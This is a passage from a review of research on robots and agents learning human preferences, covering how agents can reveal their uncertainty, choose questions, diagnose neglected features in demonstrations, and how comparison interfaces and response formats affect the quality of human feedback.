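Words leave less room for such misreadings, and an agent can choose them to correct a particular mistake the teacher is making. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tested this with a card game in *What Do You Think I Think?*. Each card has a colour, fill, number and shape, each with three possible values. The teacher knows a rule for sorting the cards into two bins, such as red cards in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2, and green cards in either. The agent has to work out which of 24 possible rules it is. After the teacher places each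 card, the agent makes a statement beginning "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". The more evenly its belief is spread over the possibilities, the more likely it is to use "I'm unsure if".

Callaghan and colleagues expected people to focus on cards that match the rule and overlook cards that would rule out the alternatives. Suppose all the red cards so far have been diamonds. "Diamonds go in bin 1" then fits as well as "red cards go in bin 1", and the teacher could rule out the diamond rule by putting a blue diamond in bin 2. A teacher who assumes that the agent has already learned the colour rule has no reason to do this.

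The agent therefore keeps a second-order belief, which is its estimate of what the teacher thinks the agent believes. It updates this estimate from the teacher's choice of cards and looks for a mismatch:

discrepancy = |belief the teacher attributes to the agent − the agent's actual belief|

If the teacher acts as though the agent is 90% sure that colour matters, and the agent is only 50% sure, the discrepancy is 0.4. The full calculation averages over several models of the teacher, which rely on resemblance to different degrees. When the result passes a threshold, the agent adds a second statement. For example, after saying that the teacher seems to want it to know that the class is shape, it might add, "but it's still possible that the Class is Fill".

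Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, who each taught three agents. The adaptive agent worked as described. The second agent gave two ordinary confidence statements when the adaptive agent would have added its correction, and the third gave two at random moments. The researchers scored each card by how much information it gave the agent, as a share of what the best available card would have given.

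After two-part feedback, people chose more informative cards for the adaptive agent than for either of the others. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average against 3.14 for each of the others. But they were no more confident that they understood what it had learned, and they did not finish sooner. They may have needed fewer cards, but the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many said that the three agents seemed alike.

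The study shows that the same kind of learner can get better examples by addressing what its teacher has misunderstood. It does not show how much stating confidence in words helps, because all three agents did so. The game is also very simple, and the agent's model covers only two of the many biases that might affect a teacher.

### What makes a display useful

A display is more likely to help if the number on it improves only when the agent gets better at what the person wants. The Tetris trainers could shrink the uncertainty bar by pressing either button, but they couldn't raise the number of lines cleared that way. A coffee robot has no such score, but it could show the estimated regret of its path. Careless answers would usually conflict and keep that estimate high, although consistently wrong ones could still lower it. None of these experiments tested such a display with people.

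Teachers also need to be able to act on what they see. A bar over a Tetris board shows that the agent has had little feedback on similar boards, but a trainer who has no opinion about the move can't give useful feedback. A wrong guess about a bin is easier to act on, because the teacher can see which rule the robot is following and choose an example that contradicts it. Huang and colleagues' learner with no feature for shape was an exception. Its teachers saw that it kept guessing wrongly and gave it more examples, but no example could have taught it the rule.

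In that case, a more precise measure of uncertainty would not have helped much. The teachers needed to know that the learner could not take shape into account. Similarly, if the coffee robot has no feature for the laptop's lid, a red light that comes on whenever the cup approaches the laptop does little to help its owner. A list of what the robot takes into account would help more, because the owner might notice that the lid is not on the list.

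## Questions that also say what the agent is unsure about

As Chao and colleagues argued, a learner's questions also give people an impression of what it knows. Later experiments suggest that this impression can be wrong unless the robot takes it into account when choosing a question or tells the person what it is unsure about.

### What people infer from a question

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that is learning to put away dishes. It has already learned that the dishes belong in a stack, but not how high to carry them. If it chooses questions only for information gain, it may ask a person to choose between a path that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and leaves them elsewhere. The heights differ clearly, so the answer is useful to the robot, but anyone watching would think it had not yet learned where the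 dishes go.

To predict what people will think, the researchers first summarise what the robot has learned. The robot draws sets of weights from its belief, plans the best path for each set, and works out the mean and standard deviation of every feature across those paths. For the dishes, the distance from the stack might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, while the height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The researchers assume that people expect a question to match this summary:

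fit = exp(−sum of squared differences between the question's means and standard deviations and the robot's)

Two paths that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, match the summary exactly, so the fit is 1. The fit falls to 0.58 if one path has a height of 0 and stacks the dishes, while the other has a height of 1 and leaves them at a distance of 1. Nearly all of the drop comes from the difference in stacking, which the robot is certain about.

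The robot combines the fits of its last few questions to estimate what the person thinks it has learned. A "revealing" question brings that impression as close as possible to what the robot has actually learned. But these questions teach the robot little, because they show paths close to what it would do anyway. For example, once it has narrowed the height to 0.2, give or take 0.02, the best-fitting question compares paths at heights of 0.18 and 0.22, and few people could choose between them.

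Habibian and colleagues therefore score each question on both counts:

score = information gain + λ × person's belief in what the robot has actually learned

When λ is 0, the robot chooses questions only by their information gain, and when λ is very large, every question is revealing. At values in between, the dish robot might ask the person to compare a path that stays low throughout with one that starts high and comes down to the stack. If the person's preferences are stable and their answers consistent, even the best question offers less information as the robot learns, so the questions become more revealing over time.

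In simulation, questions with the highest information gain left people no better informed about the robot than random questions. Revealing questions taught the robot no faster than random ones. Questions chosen by the combined score, with λ set to 1, did about as well on each measure as the better of the two methods. However, the simulated people interpreted questions by the same formula the robot used to choose them. The researchers tested this formula on 50 people online, who watched revealing questions about three features and rated how well the robot understood each one. On average, they identified the features the robot was unsure about.

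Two studies with a real Fetch arm compared the combined score with information gain alone. In the first, ten people taught the robot three tasks with each method, answering eight questions each time. They found the questions chosen with the combined score easier, more revealing and better focused on what the robot did not know, but saw no significant difference in how well it behaved afterwards.

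Ten other people took part in the second study. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 combined questions, people realised that it had learned the right shelf and position but not the right cup. After 12 information-gain questions, they were unsure about all three. In the dish task, people could stop teaching as soon as they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six combined questions, but they answered all 12 information-gain questions.

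As the robot's questions come closer to showing what it would do, its owner can also see whether it has learned the wrong thing, which a display of uncertainty alone would not reveal.

Participants also said they did not always know which part of a question to focus on. For example, one path might have the right height but fail to stack the dishes, while the other stacks them from the wrong height. The researchers expected people to choose based on whether height or stacking mattered more to them, but some were confused. The robot could have avoided this by telling them what to look at.

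### Detecting what the demonstrations left out

A robot has to identify what it is unsure about before it can tell a person. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this by looking for inconsistency in the person's demonstrations. Suppose the coffee robot's owner guides the arm across the table three times. The cup passes 38, 40 and 42 cm from the laptop, and 20, 45 and 70 cm from the person. The variance is 4 for the laptop distances and 625 for the person distances. When people deliberately control a feature, they tend to produce similar values each time, so the owner was probably not controlling the distance from the person.

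The robot can't yet tell whether the owner doesn't mind how close the cup comes or simply had too much else to think about. In the model that Merker and colleagues use, each feature has its own rationality coefficient, which measures how much attention the person gives it:

chance of a demonstration ∝ exp(sum over features of [attention × weight × feature value])

If either the attention or the weight is zero, the feature has no effect on the demonstration. The data look the same in both cases, so more demonstrations of the same kind will not distinguish them.

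Some features also vary more than others even when people are careful. To find out what counts as high variance, the researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to each possible combination of features. They recorded how much each feature varied across groups of ten demonstrations, both when demonstrators attended to it and when they ignored it. The robot compares its owner's demonstrations with both records and uses Bayes' rule to find the set of features the owner most probably neglected. With four features, there are 16 possible sets.

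The distance from an apple on the table will probably vary widely too, because nobody cares about it. The researchers therefore asked a language model, GPT-5.2, whether ignoring each feature would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and the robot disregarded the feature if the answer was no. The language model can only guess what a typical person wants, so if this owner does want the cup to stay away from the apple, the robot will never ask about it.

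When the robot finds an underspecified feature, it names the feature in a template sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns a single set of reward weights from the old and new demonstrations, assuming that the person attended mainly to the named feature in the new ones and mainly to the other features in the old ones.

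In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations that did not account for one or two features, then received up to five new demonstrations. Naming the feature diagnosed as missing worked better than naming features at random, no matter which single feature was missing. The gain was smaller for height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features often stayed low anyway.

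Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each person taught two tasks in each of three conditions, with three demonstrations per task. The robot gave no guidance in one condition, performed its current estimate of the best path in another, and named the underspecified feature in the third. Reward is scaled so that the worst and best test paths differ by 1.

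| Before the new demonstrations | Average change in reward | Tasks in which people said they emphasised the underspecified feature |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 20 of 24 |
| Robot performed its best path | −0.016 | 15 of 24 |
| Robot named the feature | +0.021 | 23 of 24 |

The improvement after naming the feature was statistically significant compared with both alternatives, but it was only about 2% of the scale. It also depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers treated old and new demonstrations alike, the reward fell by 0.017 even after the robot named the feature. When they applied the separate attention settings in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature therefore seems to have helped largely because it gave the robot a reason to assume that the person was attending to it, which a robot that has given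 no guidance cannot assume in practice.

Watching the robot's path could mislead people. After seeing it, they left out the underspecified feature in 9 of 24 tasks, more often than when they had seen nothing, according to Merker and colleagues' counts. The sentence made it clearer what to address, but not how. Some people responded to "distance to the laptop" by moving the mug as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before. In the task about distance from the person, the spread of that distance across participants was more than four times as large as without guidance.

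Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred seeing the path found it easier to make a small change to an existing movement than to invent a new one.

### A prior that separates good teaching from bad

The same researchers' next paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, uses the diagnosis to choose preference queries, so that a person who struggled to demonstrate a feature doesn't have to demonstrate it again. A robot would ordinarily start from the belief it formed from the demonstrations, but careless demonstrations can leave it confident in the wrong weight, and it must then use its first few questions to correct the mistake.

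The robot therefore edits its belief before asking a question. It first approximates the belief with a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean and a spread for each weight, and then treats the features in three ways.

| Feature | What the demonstrations show | Prior for its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | The person controlled it carefully | Confident: keep the mean and spread |
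| Distance from the person | It matters, but the person neglected it | Flat: favour no value |
| Distance from the apple | It is irrelevant to the task | Near zero |

How strongly the prior pulls the apple's weight towards zero depends on a language model, which judges the feature ten times. The calculation uses precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

precision for an irrelevant feature = share of "irrelevant" votes × median precision of the well-taught features

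If the well-taught weights have a typical standard deviation of 0.2, their precision is 25. With nine votes out of ten, the apple's precision is 22.5, so its weight has a standard deviation of about 0.21 around zero.

After these edits, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the distance from the person. A robot that chooses questions by information gain will then tend to ask for comparisons between paths that differ in that distance, without a new selection rule.

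The researchers simulated 20 cases in which a robot carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee had learned from demonstrations that neglected one or two features. On average, the edited prior led to 13.0% more reward than the ordinary belief after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest lead was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrations neglected both how close a sharp utensil came to a person and whether it pointed at them. The bell-shaped approximation alone did worse than the ordinary belief, so the improvement must have come from the edits. Shrinking only the irrelevant weights helped less than making all the edits.

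A real robot arm also followed the learned paths while carrying a knife through a kitchen. With the ordinary belief, it still passed closer to the stove or a cat after ten questions if the demonstrations had neglected the distance to that object. With the edited prior, it kept clear of both.

A wrong diagnosis makes this prior wrong too. If the robot decides that a well-taught feature was neglected, it discards what it learned about that feature and has to relearn it. In the simulations, this made the robot do worse at first, until the answers replaced the missing information. The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous. A robot that treats a carelessly taught feature as well taught will keep a wrong weight, won't ask about it, and may even tell the person to concentrate on something else. The diagnosis comes from the demonstrations and the language model, and the robot does not revise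 it as answers come in.

### Telling the person what to watch

The diagnosis also supplies a sentence to show before the questions. For example, the robot says that it is uncertain about the distance to the person, and asks its owner to focus on that when comparing the paths. It then assumes that the answer depends on nothing else:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum over features of [attention × weight × (value in A − value in B)]))

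Here the attention is zero for every feature the robot did not name. The example reuses the earlier choice, in which path A scores 2 for distance from the laptop and 0 for distance from the person, and path B scores the reverse. The robot starts with equal belief in the three sets of weights, and the table shows its belief after its owner picks path B.

| Weights (laptop, person) | Belief if the owner considered both distances | Belief if they considered only the distance from the person |
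|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.079 | 0.229 |
| (0, 1) | 0.587 | 0.404 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.333 | 0.367 |

If the owner considered both distances, choosing path B is evidence that they care more about the person than about the laptop. If they considered only the distance from the person, the choice is evidence that this distance matters to them, but much weaker evidence that it matters more than the distance from the laptop. A robot that asked its owner to focus on one distance and then used the ordinary formula, which assumes they considered both, would infer too much from the answer.

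To test the prior and the sentence, the researchers had twelve people compare simulated paths for a robot carrying coffee. Each person answered 20 questions with the prior alone, 20 with the sentence alone, 20 with both and 20 with neither. Half of each set was about a task in which the demonstrations had neglected the laptop, and half was about one in which they had neglected the person. Both the prior and the sentence significantly improved the reward the robot learned. Each gave a similar benefit alone, and together they improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate effects.

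| | Workload (0 to 100) | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prior, no sentence | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Edited prior, no sentence | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary prior, with sentence | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Edited prior, with sentence | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Only the sentence reduced workload. It also made the questions significantly easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. People tended to rank the versions with a sentence higher, but the rankings did not differ significantly.

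These results are strong for such a small study, but the conditions favoured the method. A program, rather than the participants, generated the demonstrations, neglecting exactly one feature each time, and the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The researchers also told participants what to want and measured success against a reward they had chosen themselves. Someone who has to balance four aims may reasonably weight them differently from the researchers and so seem to make mistakes, while someone who only has to notice which path stays farther from the laptop will almost always give the expected answer. Some of the benefit of the sentence may therefore come from removing a judgement that the robot would need its real owner to make.

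In simulation, adding the sentence to the ordinary prior made the robot perform worse in the long run, even though the same combination helped real people. This is probably because the simulated people, unlike real people, considered every feature even without guidance, so narrowing their attention only removed information.

The robot cannot easily learn from narrow answers how to trade one feature against another. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected one feature and a sentence named it, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The method limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so the other weights had to shrink as the robot became surer that the named feature mattered. For example, if the person weight grows to 0.9, the laptop weight can be no higher than about 0.44, even if the demonstrations had correctly put it at 0.7. The decline did not appear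 when the demonstrations had neglected two features.

One participant liked being told what to focus on, and another found teaching easier when they knew what the robot was uncertain about. But a third preferred to balance the features themselves, and a fourth was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. The researchers suggest drawing the person's attention to more features as the robot learns, so that later questions would ask the person to balance them. They have not tested when to do this, or whether changing the instructions halfway would confuse people.

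### Does naming a feature steer the answer?

The robot's request to focus on one feature is supposed to change how people answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* models this by setting the attention to all other features to zero, which is correct only if people do exactly what the robot asks. Suppose the owner gives both features equal weight and is asked to focus on the distance from the person, but still picks path A to protect the laptop. The robot treats this choice as a judgement about the distance alone. Its belief in the weights (1, 0), under which that distance doesn't matter, rises from 0.333 to 0.612.

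Experiments on food choices suggest that people follow such instructions to different degrees. *Evidence accumulation, not ‘self-control’, explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* describes a task in which people chose foods after being told to focus on health, focus on taste or respond naturally. In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, people differed in how much they could increase the weight they gave to healthiness or reduce the weight they gave to taste. Those who were better at one adjustment tended to be better at some of the others. A robot could estimate how closely its owner follows the request, for instance by occasionally asking a question whose answer it already knows, instead of assuming that the owner considers only one feature.

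Even small changes in a question's wording can change people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the rewards in a delivery game and then asked them to compare short stretches of driving. Some were asked "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the path that had collected more reward so far. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect in the same game, but with only nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

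Wording can also steer people in an unintended direction. In a version of the game where tunnels led to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping they would judge the paths by where the vehicle ended up. Instead, people shifted significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. Training people to judge paths in a particular way, or displaying the relevant numbers beside each path, had larger effects than rewording the question.

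Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as useful because the answers fit the learning formula better. All their participants had learned the same reward, so the wording presumably changed how they turned that reward into a choice, not what they wanted. In a home, these two effects may be harder to tell apart. If the laptop is old and its owner wouldn't mind getting it wet, a request to focus on the laptop still implies that it matters. The owner may pick the path that stays farther from it just to be helpful, and the robot will then learn a preference the owner doesn't have.

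Neither study by Merker and colleagues could detect this problem, because the researchers had told participants that all the named features mattered. In their first paper, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations. It could also ask this before a preference query, or offer "I don't mind" as an answer.

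## Interfaces for comparing behaviours

A person can answer "I don't mind" only if the interface offers that option. To compare two behaviours well, they have to see both, notice the differences that matter, judge by the same standard each time, and have a way to reject both. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) complains that researchers usually treat the interface as an implementation detail, even though it affects the quality of the answers they collect.

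### Seeing both behaviours

The standard screen plays two short clips side by side. In Christiano and colleagues' version, according to Shi, the left and right keys choose a clip, the up key records a tie and the down key means "can't tell". Even an easy question takes a while because the person has to watch the clips. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had people compare clips of a robot arm moving a can between tables. The clips lasted up to eight seconds, and people using a standard screen spent about 12 seconds on each pair.

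A drawing is quicker to view if only the route matters. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, drew two routes for a factory vehicle on a map, together with the traffic rules the person had set. The person could quickly see how long each route was and which rules it broke. But a map would not show other details of a motion, such as a cup tilting. Hirota describes another way to cut viewing time, in which the person watches one trajectory and says how a better one would differ.

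People can also compare many behaviours at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) arrange a whole round of clips in a ring-shaped chart. A clustering program puts similar movements next to each other and joins small groups into larger ones towards the outer edge. The person clicks on two groups, watches the clips, removes any that don't belong, and chooses the group that is closer to what they want. Grey lines across the ring mark suggested comparisons, on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees, and coloured lines mark those the person has already made.

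Choosing between a group of five clips and a group of three could produce 15 pairwise comparisons. When the researchers used every pair, their agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. They now sample only as many pairs as the larger group has clips, which is five in this example.

Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used both the chart and the standard screen to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. In 21 minutes, the chart yielded on average 86.7% more comparisons than the standard screen, and 10.8% of them were wrong, against 12.8% with the standard screen. One decision about two groups counts as several comparisons, so people did not make 86.7% more judgements. The chart led to a better robot for seven of the ten people, though the average improvement was not statistically significant. Most people called the chart more efficient and the standard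 screen easier. Even the person who trained the best robot found the standard screen "less cognitively demanding".

Simulations suggest that the choice of groups matters a lot. Kompatscher and colleagues gave each method the same number of comparisons. Groups chosen by the networks' disagreement produced worse agents than ordinary pairs did. Groups chosen by a simulated person, who spread the comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best, produced agents at least as good as those trained on pairs. However, the simulated person knew the true reward of every clip, while a real person has to find good comparisons by looking.

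Slow query generation is a problem for both screens. In the ten-person study, retraining the model and making new clips took about two minutes after every three minutes of feedback, so people spent around two fifths of each session waiting. These waits appear in the data as long gaps between answers, which a researcher could mistake for hard thinking unless the system records when each clip was ready. Asking in batches shortens the wait. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes a configurable set of feedback screens for researchers and recommends showing behaviour recorded in advance. Nobody then has to wait for an agent to train, but the clips cannot show what an agent is currently learning.

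### Noticing the differences that matter

Before building their system, Lyu and colleagues watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of clips. One person failed to notice the can bumping the table. In the main study, 21 people used a standard screen and then went through a list of features with the researchers. All 21 had considered collisions, but 8 had overlooked the angle between the can and the gripper, 14 the contact force and 18 the power use. People can't see force or power in a video, but they can see the angle, which would be one of the most important features for a robot carrying coffee.

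Their system, FARPLS, adds buttons that jump to moments such as a collision or the highest point of the path, and repeats that part of both clips. It also draws a graph for the most unusual feature of each trajectory, which it finds by computing

unusualness = |value − average value| / standard deviation

Suppose the coffee robot's paths pass 40 cm from the laptop on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A path that passes at 12 cm is 2.8 standard deviations below the average, so the interface will probably show the person a graph of laptop distance. But it can miss features that are important without being unusual. If every path tilts the cup too far, the tilt won't stand out and the interface won't graph it.

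Long written answers are hard to compare for similar reasons. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break two answers into short claims and shows them in two columns. Claims barely related to the user's question are fainter, and lines, each labelled with a keyword, connect similar claims across the columns. The person can still open the full text.

In a test with 160 people, this display made choices 4.7% more accurate than plain text did, measured by agreement with the preferences recorded in a public dataset. The gain was 6.4% when people were unsure of their answer. Participants also took 18 seconds longer on average. A smaller study with 36 people found that ordering the claims by relevance helped them focus on key information, and that the links made comparing easier. Shi and colleagues do not recommend the display for judging tone, style or coherence, which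 are lost when an answer is turned into a list. The display also depends on how well the language model rates relevance, so if the model fades the one claim that makes an answer dangerous, people may well skip it.

Sometimes the two clips are too alike to tell apart. The person then answers slowly, presses the tie button, or gives a different answer when shown the pair again. Choosing questions by information gain avoids most such pairs. Highlighting can make some of the remaining pairs easier to compare, but it may change what the person bases the answer on. One FARPLS user chose by power use when two clips matched on the features he cared about most. If a robot has no feature for power use, it will attribute that choice to some other small difference between the paths.

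### Keeping to one standard

People often work out what they want while answering. One of the 12 people in the first FARPLS study at first believed that the robot must never knock a can over, because it would not be able to pick it up again. Collisions became less important to him after he saw a clip in which the robot picked up a fallen can, so his answers would have depended on the order of the clips.

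This kind of order effect shows up when a person sees an early pair again late in the session and answers differently. To reduce it, FARPLS starts with clips that differ widely and moves to closer comparisons only after the person has seen every type of movement in the collection. A few practice questions that don't count would serve much the same purpose.

Position on the screen can also affect which clip a person picks. If the system assigns clips to the left and right at random and a person picks the left one 120 times out of 200, chance alone would produce an imbalance that large less than 1% of the time. Random assignment keeps the robot from learning a false preference for whatever usually appears on the left, although it does not remove the person's bias.

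Comparing many pairs can also tire people. One person called comparing 36 pairs "incredibly tedious", and participants in the main FARPLS study had to make 115 comparisons. These covered 105 different pairs and 10 repeats, spaced through the session to check whether people still gave the same answer. Half of the 42 participants used FARPLS and half used the standard screen. Both groups answered the repeats, but only the FARPLS group received a message afterwards, which praised them if their answers matched and suggested a break if they didn't.

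| | Standard screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs answered the same way | 79% | 89% |
| Total answering time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, while those in effort and confidence were not. If people have only two possible answers and their mistakes are independent, 79% agreement means that they pick the wrong clip about 12% of the time, and 89% means about 6%. Halving the error rate is usually worth an extra five seconds per question. People also seem to judge their own consistency poorly, since the standard group felt nearly as confident.

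Answering time is a poor measure of fatigue because it fell over the session in both groups, most likely as people got used to the task. A drop in agreement on repeated pairs is a better sign, although ten repeats are too few to show when a given person got tired. The surest way to reduce fatigue is to ask about fewer pairs. Many FARPLS users still felt overwhelmed by the number they had to compare.

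Lyu and colleagues changed the order of the questions, the display and the messages together, so the study cannot show which change helped. Consistent answers are also not necessarily right, because someone who always followed the graph would be perfectly consistent even about a feature that did not matter to them. The researchers did not train a robot on the answers, which would have been a stronger test.

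### Six ways to record an opinion

A choice between two clips records which one the person prefers, but not by how much or whether they think either is any good. Ou, Mayer and colleagues compared six response formats in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, published in 2026). A program proposed summaries of a news article or colour settings for a photo, then used the person's responses to make new proposals. After four rounds, people could stop once they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20. Each format had 30 participants for summaries and 30 for photos, or 360 across all six formats.

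| Format | What the person does | Effort and use |
|---|---|---|
| One slider | Rates a single option | More rounds than with pairs or several sliders, and more time per option |
| Pair | Picks one of two, or neither as better | Shortest rounds |
| Several sliders | Rates each of several options | Longer rounds, but less time per option than one slider |
| Strict ranking | Orders several options without ties | More "I don't know" answers for summaries |
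| Ranking with ties | Orders several options, with ties allowed | More ties than with pairs |
| Ranking on a scale | Places several options between "terrible" and "excellent", with ties allowed | Most ties |

Every format had a separate "I don't know" option. According to the fitted model, people judging summaries chose it about six times as often when the ranking was strict as when it allowed ties. Some of them presumably meant that two summaries were equally good and had no other way to say so.

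Ou and colleagues conclude that the ranking on a scale beat all the other formats for both tasks, based on people's own ratings and the program's estimates of how good its proposals were. Their statistics support this for photos. For summaries, the ranking on a scale did better than the single slider, but not significantly better than the several sliders or the other two rankings, and pairs scored higher than it did. The program discarded ties and "I don't know" answers because it could not use them, so collecting many ties did little to improve a format's results. The study never repeated a question, so it cannot show which format gives the most consistent answers.

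Their guidelines are still sensible. They advise against using a single slider for a series of judgements, because people's use of the scale drifts. Comparing pairs suits cases where speed matters most. If the agent can ask only a few questions, they recommend ranking options on a scale, which collects more information per question. They also want separate ways to say "equal" and "I don't know". If people rank without a scale, one option should carry over from each round to the next to connect the rounds.

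Much of this extra detail gets lost later. Shi reviews six interfaces for teaching agents and language models, and all six reduce the person's input to pairwise choices. For InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers give 36 pairs, all based on one person's reading of the same nine texts. The researchers therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together in training to stop the model from fitting them too closely.

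### When both options are bad

Suppose both of the coffee robot's paths swing the cup over the owner's lap. If the owner picks path A, the robot learns only that A is better than path B. The answer model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the owner's choices can't reveal that both paths are bad. A run of "can't tell" answers might reveal it, but only if the interface offers that option and people don't take it to mean something else.

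Asking for a rating beside the choice can show that a person dislikes both options. Shi and colleagues note that the people who ranked answers for InstructGPT also rated each one from 1 to 7. In Metz and colleagues' system, a designer can turn on any combination of rating sliders, drag-and-drop rankings, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions, so a person who dislikes both options can show the agent something better. A "neither" button is simpler, and the agent could respond to it by searching for quite different paths instead of small variations on the same two.

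Early in training, it is normal for both behaviours in a pair to be bad. A simulated robot that has just started to learn mostly falls over. Kompatscher and colleagues warn that if people only teach it that standing is better than lying down, it will learn to stand still. Comparing a robot that crawls forward with one that lies still is more useful, even though neither is walking, because it teaches the robot that moving forward is better. So a "neither" button should record that the person finds both behaviours bad, but the person should still be asked to compare them.

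In the factory study, Wilde and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a route that obeyed every rule the person had drawn on the map. The system then offered faster routes that broke some of the rules. Whenever it asked about the same trip again, it paired a new route with the one the person had preferred, so they could always keep the old one. After at most 20 choices, the vehicle's performance had improved by 14% on average. However, because every new route is compared with one the person has already accepted, the system may learn little about other parts of the map.

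### Correcting the agent's conclusions in words

All of these interfaces improve the person's answer but leave the agent to interpret it. An agent can also state its interpretation and let the person correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) does this for choices between films and between actions in moral dilemmas.

A language model first writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten named features, such as emotional depth, action and humour for films. After each choice, the person sees statements about the three features on which the two options differ most. Someone who picks a moving drama over a silly comedy might see a statement that they love emotional depth. In one version, the person keeps or removes each statement. In another, they change its level on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

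For the first version, the system turns the edits into a starting estimate for each feature:

starting estimate = sum of the values the person kept / number of times the feature appeared

Suppose emotional depth appears four times, with inferred values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. If the person keeps all four, the estimate is 0.6, and if they remove the last two, it falls to 0.4. The system then rescales these estimates and uses them as the starting point for fitting weights to the person's choices, with a penalty for moving far from that point. This lets the edits shift the result without overruling the choices.

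About 450 people took part in each experiment, and each made 20 choices. The table shows how much the edits improved predictions of choices the model had not seen, and how strongly people preferred the edited summary of their tastes to the unedited one. A positive preference score means people preferred the edited summary.

| | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference, dilemmas | Preference, films |
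|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Using the named features improved accuracy more than editing them did. Before any edits, they raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with the same number of random combinations of the language model's internal measurements. Edits helped most when the person had made only a few choices, which is when a household robot would need them.

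People who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the edited summary, but it predicted their choices no better. They may have liked it because it repeated their own edits back to them. People also judged summaries made with the original settings, while Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy with settings they chose afterwards, so the preference and accuracy results do not describe exactly the same model.

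If the coffee robot summarised what it had learned as "you care about the laptop and don't mind the cup passing close to you", an owner who had watched only the laptop could notice the mistake. But owners can correct the summary only if they know their preferences better than their answers suggest, and they may agree with a summary that is wrong. The robot should still test the edited version on a few new pairs.

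## Comparison with evaluative feedback and demonstrations

Instead of comparing paths, the coffee robot's owner could approve or disapprove of a single path, or take hold of the arm and guide it across the table. These methods can give the robot more or less information than a comparison, and they require different things of the person and the robot.

### How much information an answer can carry

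An answer with n possible values can carry at most log₂(n) bits. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down has two possible values, so it can carry at most 1 bit, the same as a choice between two paths. A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits.

There are N! ways to rank N options (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), so a ranking can carry at most log₂(N!) bits. That is 4.6 bits for four options and 18.5 bits for nine. Each ranking of nine answers used for InstructGPT gave 36 pairs, but those pairs can't carry 36 bits, because many of them follow from the others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C.

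In a demonstration, the person picks one path out of all those the robot could follow, so the demonstration provides at most log₂ of the number of feasible paths in bits of information. With 1,024 feasible paths, the maximum is 10 bits.

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) built a taxonomy partly on such counts. For each kind of teaching, they count the possible responses, the actions the person has to look at, the actions the person gives back, and the person's options for stepping in partway through a run. In a game with four controls and runs of ten steps, for example, someone giving a demonstration looks at nothing beforehand and supplies ten actions. That allows about a million sequences, or 20 bits, though many of those sequences would be useless. Someone giving approval watches ten steps and responds once. Someone comparing two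 runs watches twenty steps. Someone who marks each step of a run as good or bad can respond in 2¹⁰ ways, so this kind of critique can carry 10 bits.

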